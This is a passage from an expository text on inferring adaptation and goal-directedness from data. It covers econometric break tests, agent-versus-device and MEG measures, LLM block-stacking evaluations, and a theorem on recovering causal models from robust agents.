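In the inflation example, suppose a researcher has twenty years of annual records from before the change in inflation and twenty from after it. In each period, inflation varies around its average with a standard deviation of one point, and unemployment varies around its line with the same standard deviation. If average inflation rises from 2% to 6%, the researcher will miss the resulting shift in the line about one time in five, even if expectations adjust at once. If average inflation rises only to 3%, the line shifts by half a point,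 and the researcher will miss the shift about seven times in ten.

Some kinds of adaptation are much harder to detect than these. Hendry and Santos simulated two variables that influence each other over time, and radically changed every coefficient for the last quarter of the sample without changing the long-run averages. The Chow test, a standard test for a break, detected the change less than 13% of the time at a 1% significance level. When they instead shifted only the intercepts, by five standard deviations of the noise, the Chow test detected the change almost every time, even if it lasted for a single period. They therefore designed their own test to detect shifts in averages. If people respond to a new policy by reacting differently to ups and downs, but behave the same on average, their test probably won't detect it.

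Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, found another weakness in the usual tests for changes in an equation's coefficients. In the early 1980s the Federal Reserve began to respond much more strongly to inflation. In Lubik and Surico's simulated economy, such a change alters both the coefficients of the equations that economists usually estimate and the size of the errors in those equations. The usual tests assume that the errors are equally large before and after, so they are likely to miss the change in the coefficients. When Lubik and Surico allowed the size of the errors to change, they found that the coefficients had changed too, in both the simulated data and actual American data.

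Ericsson and Irons's survey is therefore weak evidence that people don't adapt, since many of the tests it counts could have missed adaptation. The simulations by Lindé and by Lubik and Surico assume that people adapt, so they show what the tests can miss but not how much real people adapt. Lubik and Surico's result for American data is more direct evidence of adaptation, though a change in the economy at about the same time as the new policy could also have altered the coefficients.

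When a test rejects super exogeneity, economists face the same ambiguity as the researcher with twenty hospitals. Hendry and Santos list three ways the condition can fail. People may have changed how they respond to the input. The fitted coefficient may have changed although the effect of interest has not. Or the equation may never have measured that effect properly, which can happen if a hidden factor influences both the input and y.

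### Telling an agent from a confounder

Records can sometimes separate the two explanations, especially if they cover several years. Suppose the medicine's effect in one of the twenty hospitals rises from 1.0 to 1.5 in March. If the doctors learn from their patients, they will raise the share they treat from 50% to 65%, but only after March. If the hospital instead starts to receive sicker patients, and the records don't include severity, the fitted models of treatment and outcome will probably change at the same time.

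The order of events can mislead us about what caused what. Doctors who read in February that a stronger version is coming may start to prescribe more before it arrives. A hidden factor can also affect one variable sooner than the other, as when sicker patients get a higher dose today but their slower recovery appears in next month's records. And if a hospital reports its figures only once a year, we can't tell from them whether a change happened in March or April.

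A change that begins with the prescribing rule is more informative. For example, a factory fire might cause a shortage that forces doctors to prescribe less. In the twenty hospitals, the medicine would work as well as before, because the influence runs only from the effect to the share. In the hospitals where severity is missing from the records, the fitted outcome model is 1.5(a − m) − 0.5D, so reducing a by one unit lowers its intercept by 1.5. This amounts to a super exogeneity test in which prescribing is the input and the recovery equation should stay fixed. The test works only if the shortage doesn't affect recovery in any other way and doctors don't start saving the medicine for the patients who need it most, which would create the confounding that the researcher is looking for.

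The researcher can also check whether the dependence grows with experience, which would suggest that doctors are learning. Suppose each hospital estimates the medicine's effect from its own past patients, half of them treated, and sets its share by the same formula. The correlation between the share and the true effect across hospitals will be about 0.88 after 40 patients and about 0.99 after 400. Newly opened hospitals have no past patients to learn from, so their shares should be unrelated to the effect. A hidden confounder, however, would make the fitted models vary together in new hospitals too.

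A new hospital may copy its prescribing rule from an older one with similar patients, just as a new thermostat's design reflects what its designer already knew about heaters. Doctors may also know things that aren't in the records. In hospitals where sicker patients get more medicine, severity is a confounder only because doctors see and respond to it. An agent and a hidden confounder can therefore both be present, and evidence for one is not evidence against the other.

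Kenton and colleagues' experiments suggest another check, since an agent stops responding to an outcome that its decision no longer affects. Nature sometimes does this, for instance when bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic. If the medicine stopped working in all twenty hospitals and their doctors knew, the formula would give a share of 20% everywhere, and there would be no differences left to vary together. If the hospitals with unrecorded severity went on prescribing as before, their fitted outcome model would become

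E[R | D] = 1.5(a − m) − 1.5D

with the same intercept, so the dependence would remain. In practice, those doctors would probably stop prescribing a useless medicine too. The dependence would then disappear in both groups of hospitals, and the researcher would learn little.

Using an outcome that the treatment could not have affected, such as a health score from the day before treatment, is often easier because doctors can go on prescribing as usual. In the twenty hospitals, the lottery makes this earlier score unrelated to treatment, so if untreated patients are alike everywhere, the test should find no dependence when the researcher uses the score in place of recovery. If unrecorded severity lowers the earlier score as much as it lowers recovery, the intercept of the fitted model is again 1.5(a − m), and the test can detect the confounder. A rejection with the earlier score therefore points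 to a hidden factor. If the test rejects only with recovery, adaptation becomes more likely, but a hidden factor that affects patients only after treatment, such as the care they get at home, could produce the same pattern if doctors consider it when prescribing.

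## Recognising an agent from its behaviour alone

Sometimes a researcher has only one system to study, cannot change its surroundings, and must rely on a record of what it observed and did. The researcher can use several methods to try to infer from this record whether the system was pursuing a goal, mostly by testing how well a goal predicts its behaviour.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. We describe a system as a device if we state what it does in response to each input. We describe it as an agent if we state what it is trying to achieve and work out its actions from that. Both descriptions are available for any system, so the question is which one predicts better. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

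P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where M_g is the probability of the observed actions averaged over a set of possible goals, and M_d is their probability averaged over a set of device rules. A description that makes the actions more probable also allows us to store them in fewer bits, so this amounts to asking which description compresses the behaviour more.

A falling stone is easier to predict from physics than from a desire to reach the ground, which wouldn't explain its parabolic path. A thermostat is a borderline case because its rule and its goal are about equally short. The network that chooses moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, but its goal is simply to win. Orseau and colleagues therefore think there is a strong case for describing it as an agent, even though it only reacts to the board. Under the adaptation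 definition, a frozen network like this generally isn't an agent.

The calculation was tested on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. If the triangle was an agent, its goal was one of the balloons and it could make mistakes. If it was a device, each move depended on its last move and whatever was in front of it. The table gives −ln P for each description, and a lower number means a better prediction.

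| What the triangle did | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Followed the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moved at random | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the triangle that went straight to a balloon, the difference of 6.85 means odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The triangle that switched goals looks like an agent only because the calculation allowed for switching. Without this, its score as an agent was 92.1, and the device description would have scored much better. A researcher who hasn't thought of the right kind of agent may therefore conclude that there is no agent.

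The choice of devices also matters. If they include every computable rule, with shorter rules weighted more heavily, one of those rules is a planning program with the goal written into it. The device description can then never score worse than the agent description by more than the penalty for that program's length. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing slow programs. They also propose an extra penalty on goals, because the calculation doesn't penalize agents for planning time and everything might otherwise look like an agent. They call their definition relative because they accept that the result depends on the observer.

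Kenton and colleagues object that the method can't work when a system has very few possible behaviours, because no goal is shorter than a statement of what the system does. For example, if the mouse that chooses a side without seeing the cheese goes right in 20 runs out of 20, it could be a device that goes right with an unknown probability, or an agent that wants the cheese and makes mistakes with an unknown probability. If all values of the unknown probability are equally likely beforehand, each would produce this result with probability 1/21. The runs therefore don't favour either explanation, and 2,000 such runs wouldn't either.

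Observing the mouse in more situations helps to tell an agent from a device. If the mouse sees the cheese before moving and heads for it in ten runs with the cheese on each side, the device hypothesis needs a separate probability for each position and gives the runs a probability of 1/11 × 1/11 = 1/121. The agent hypothesis still gives them a probability of 1/21, so the odds are nearly 6 to 1 in favour of an agent. But a frozen program with the rule "head for the cheese" would have the same odds over the device.

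Kenton and colleagues also object that the method can mistake something that succeeds by accident, such as the rock that fits the pipe, for an agent. Larger sets of actions don't solve this problem.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare a goal with pure chance instead of with a device. For a single decision, they predict that a system with utility U will follow the policy

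π_β(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β · E[U | d′, s])

where s is what the system observes, d is its choice, and β measures how reliably it pursues the goal. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always makes the best choice. Of all the policies that achieve a given expected utility, this is the most random, so it assumes as little as possible beyond the goal and the level of success. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is then

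MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n)]

where π is the system's actual policy and n is the number of options. When there are several decisions, the formula adds up their contributions.

In their example a mouse sees whether the cheese is on the left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. Its utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The best prediction has β = log 2, which gives the correct choice a probability of 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8. The score is

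0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 − log 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that chooses at random scores 0. We can read the score as the average evidence from each run. Ten runs typically favour the goal over chance by a factor of about 7 for a mouse that scores 0.19, and by a factor of 1,024 for the mouse that always goes towards the cheese. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese's location predicts its behaviour just as well.

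The score does not change if we multiply every utility by the same number, and it is zero for any outcome that the system can't affect. If the goal is unknown, a researcher can search a class of utility functions and take the highest score. If the class is so broad that utility can depend directly on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some utility function in the class rewards exactly what the system did. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards its own text would therefore be uninformative.

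The measure was tried on a 4-by-10 grid, where a program has to reach a goal without being blown off a cliff.

| Squares in the goal region | Score for the true reward | Score for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

All these policies were optimal. The scores in the middle column fall, apart from a slight rise in the last row. MacDermott and colleagues attribute the fall to success at an easier task being weaker evidence of deliberate effort. The right-hand column stays high because the program always heads for the nearest goal squares, as it would if only those squares were rewarded. In the first row, the search found nothing as good as the true reward, which illustrates their warning that the search gives only a lower bound.

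Mistakes reduced the score sharply. When a program chose at random 10% of the time, its score for the true reward was only 2.4, although the best utility function found still scored 26.1. The formula models an agent as avoiding serious mistakes more carefully than minor ones. A program that errs equally often everywhere will sometimes fall off the cliff, which probably makes its behaviour look much less directed at the reward than it is.

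MEG doesn't solve the problem of accidental success either. If a rock could have had any of eight sizes and only one blocks the pipe, a rock of that size gets the maximum score, log 8. Researchers also can't calculate MEG from a record of behaviour alone. To work out what an agent would do, they have to know the environment's rules or be able to run other policies in it.

Kenton and colleagues' algorithm gives different answers for the same mouse depending on whether the modeller treats the cheese's position as a mechanism or as an ordinary variable. MEG gives the same answer in both cases, which MacDermott and colleagues claim as an advantage. This makes MEG easier to apply, but it also means that MEG can't distinguish a mouse that changes its rule from a program whose fixed rule already covers both positions. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring MEG under interventions might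 help.

### Language models that could do better

A system may want something and be bad at getting it, so poor results are weak evidence that it has no goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by comparing a model's performance with what its own abilities should allow:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

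The tasks involve wooden blocks in a text-based simulation. In one, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using measurements with an error of about 10%. If one block is 9 cm tall and another 8 cm, a single measurement of each will put them in the wrong order about one time in five. Nine measurements of each reduce this to less than 1%. The model can take as many measurements as it likes, so the task tests whether it will choose to take enough.

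Everitt and colleagues first test how accurately the model estimates a block's height when that is its only task. They then simulate the towers it would build with that accuracy. A tower of two blocks picked at random from five has an average height of 15 cm. If the simulated towers average 17.4 cm and the model's actual towers average 16.8 cm, the model scores (16.8 − 15)/(17.4 − 15) = 0.75. In other tasks, the model must build two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with random interference and irrelevant text from Wikipedia.

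They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, and every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and continued without doing so. The length of the text the model had to read did not explain the drop in measurements. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement but did no better than other models when it also had to choose the arrangement.

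The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four main tasks, which suggests that the score measures something stable. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped but did not bring it to full ability. Newer models have since replaced all eight, so the method is now more interesting than the ranking.

The block-stacking score measures how fully a model serves a goal that someone has given it, which is different from whether the model is an agent. Everitt and colleagues point out that training may have taught models to keep their answers short. A model whose only goal was brevity would score badly with the blocks while pursuing that goal very well. A program with a fixed rule for measuring and stacking could get a full score.

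*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) partly tests for adaptation by changing the environment in controlled ways. Its agent coped well with changes that left the task equally difficult, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behaviour. The study also looks for information about the goal in the model's internal activity. Such information might distinguish two systems that behave alike.

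### Boundaries and entropy in raw data

All these methods begin with a system that somebody has already separated from its surroundings. Unsupervised agent discovery starts instead from a table of unlabelled measurements and looks for groups of variables that might be agents. One proposal uses the idea of a Markov blanket, a set of variables through which all influence between the inside and outside of a system must pass. A candidate group has sensors, actuators and internal variables, and should satisfy

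I(inside; outside | sensors, actuators) ≈ 0

where I is mutual information. For a thermostat, knowing the weather should tell us nothing more about its internal switch once we know the sensor's reading and the heater's output. The condition can hold only approximately, because real boundaries leak.

A rock has a boundary too, so having one isn't enough to make something an agent. The method can also miscount systems. If a hundred thermostats receive the same readings and respond identically, their internal variables predict one another perfectly, and an algorithm that groups variables by mutual information will merge them into one. Finding the boundary is therefore at best a first step, and a researcher still has to look for a goal.

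Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, looks for the goal itself in the data. Goal-directed systems reach the same end from many starting points, so their entropy falls. If a mouse is equally likely to start in any of eight squares and always ends up at the cheese, the entropy of its position falls from 3 bits to 0. But the entropy of a ball's position also falls when the ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl. Samengo emphasizes the role of the observer, who has to pick out the part of the world in which entropy falls.

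### Inferring who responds to whom

If we already know that the systems in a record are agents, we can use their goals to infer causes. Suppose one car follows 30 metres behind another at the same speed, and the driver in front slows down by 5 metres per second. The second driver would hit the first car after six seconds, so she brakes. If the first car had not slowed down, she would have had no reason to brake. This suggests that the first driver's action caused the second's, even if we see it only once.

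*Causal Discovery and Inference for Autonomous-Agent Interactions* (Howard, 2025) develops this kind of reasoning for self-driving cars. The thesis first tests standard causal discovery methods on recordings of real traffic. It then introduces a system that does better than those methods, which treats drivers as decision-makers and simulates what would have happened if they had acted differently. A second version, which also estimates what each driver is trying to achieve, performs about as well but can represent more kinds of interaction. *Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles* (Howard, Hawes and Kunze, 2025) uses such estimates to explain why vehicles react to one another.

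This works because most drivers want to avoid a crash. Without such an assumption, the record may not show who is responding to whom. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) gives an example in which a red and a blue agent in a corridor always step in the same direction. One leads and the other copies, but watching them can't reveal which. The paper's test is to force the red agent to go left. If the blue agent then goes right, it can't be copying. If it goes left, the odds are only 2 to 1 that it is copying, because a leader would have gone left half the time.

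### One behaviour, many goals

The same difficulty affects every attempt to infer a goal from behaviour. A mouse in the original room goes right every time. The cheese there is mostly on the right, and the ice usually lets the mouse go where it chose. The mouse may want the cheese, it may like being on the right side of the room, or it may be a frozen program that always chooses right. The table shows what each kind of mouse would choose after it had time to learn about a change.

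| | Original room | Cheese moves to the left | Ice reverses most choices | Both change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the cheese | Right | Left | Left | Right |
| Wants to be on the right | Right | Right | Left | Left |
| Frozen program | Right | Right | Right | Right |

We cannot tell the three mice apart by watching them only in the original room, however long we watch. Moving the cheese identifies the mouse that wants it, and changing the ice separates the mouse that wants to be on the right from the one running a frozen program. But no change to the room would distinguish the frozen program from a mouse that simply enjoys choosing right. We could prefer the simpler goal, but "wants the cheese" and "wants to be on the right" are both simple.

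Knowing an agent's goal isn't enough to predict what it will do in new conditions, because its behaviour also depends on what it believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) constructs, in a proof, a model that exactly reproduces an agent's observed interactions. The model sets outcomes that the observations leave open to 0 under one intervention and 1 under another. The observations can't rule out this model, so they can't determine how the two interventions compare.

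*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) draws the stronger conclusion that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively from a system's behaviour or internal states. It recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many interacting agents. The table supports a more limited view, because an experimenter can at least rule out some goals by moving the cheese.

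### What robust behaviour reveals

Behaviour is much more informative if we see how a system copes with many different changes. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that, in a broad class of decision problems, anyone who knows the best policy under a large enough set of changes can reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects the agent's utility. An agent that always adopts the best policy must therefore have learned that model, at least in the sense that its choices contain the information needed to reconstruct it.

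The proof uses the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose that a mouse picks one of two boxes, on a floor without ice, and the cheese is in the right-hand box with a probability q that we don't know. An experimenter now moves any cheese from the right-hand box to the left-hand one in a share m of the runs, and the mouse has time to learn this. The cheese is then on the right with probability (1 − m)q, and the mouse should switch sides when this falls below one half. If we raise m gradually and the mouse switches at m = 4/9, we can infer that

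q = 0.5 / (1 − 4/9) = 0.9

We can see the direction of causes in the same way. Suppose a lamp is usually lit when the cheese is on the right, and the mouse goes right when it is lit. If the experimenter starts switching the lamp at random and the mouse stops using it as a guide, the mouse has learned that the lamp doesn't move the cheese.

Real agents are not perfect, so Richens and Everitt also consider agents whose expected utility falls short of the best by at most δ, their regret. The reconstructed probabilities are then approximate, and when δ is small, their errors grow in proportion to it. If the mouse tolerates a success rate up to 5 percentage points below the best, it may switch anywhere between m = 0.42 and m = 0.47, and we would estimate q to be between 0.86 and 0.95. Weak causal links may be missing from the reconstructed graph. Richens and Everitt also prove that an approximate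 causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

This result makes the failure of ICM useful to researchers. If they know that the agent adapts and what it wants, they can use its policy to learn about the mechanisms around it.

The theorem's conditions are demanding. Richens and Everitt assume that we know the utility function, so we can't use the theorem to find out what the mouse wants. We also need to see the agent's policy under every mixture of a large class of interventions. The theorem holds for "almost all" decision problems, which excludes cases where a variable affects the outcome but not its expected value. Such exceptions, like violations of faithfulness, are more likely if someone has tuned the numbers.

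The theorem also covers only tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't influence the environment. It applies to the mouse with two boxes but not to the mouse on the ice, whose choice affects where it ends up. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a paper by Matteo Ceriscioli and Karthika Mohan which, according to its title, extends the result to agents whose decisions do influence the environment. In *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents* (2026), Ceriscioli proposes to work out more generally when researchers can recover causal knowledge from agents.

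Good behaviour under many changes doesn't prove that a system adapts. A frozen program could read the value of m from a display and follow the rule "go right if m is below 4/9". It would make the same choices as the mouse, and we could infer q from them, but the knowledge would have come from its designers or its training. To tell it apart from the mouse, we would have to make a change that the display doesn't show, such as putting the cheese on the right less often to begin with. The mouse would learn to switch sides at a lower value of m, while the program would keep switching at 4/9.
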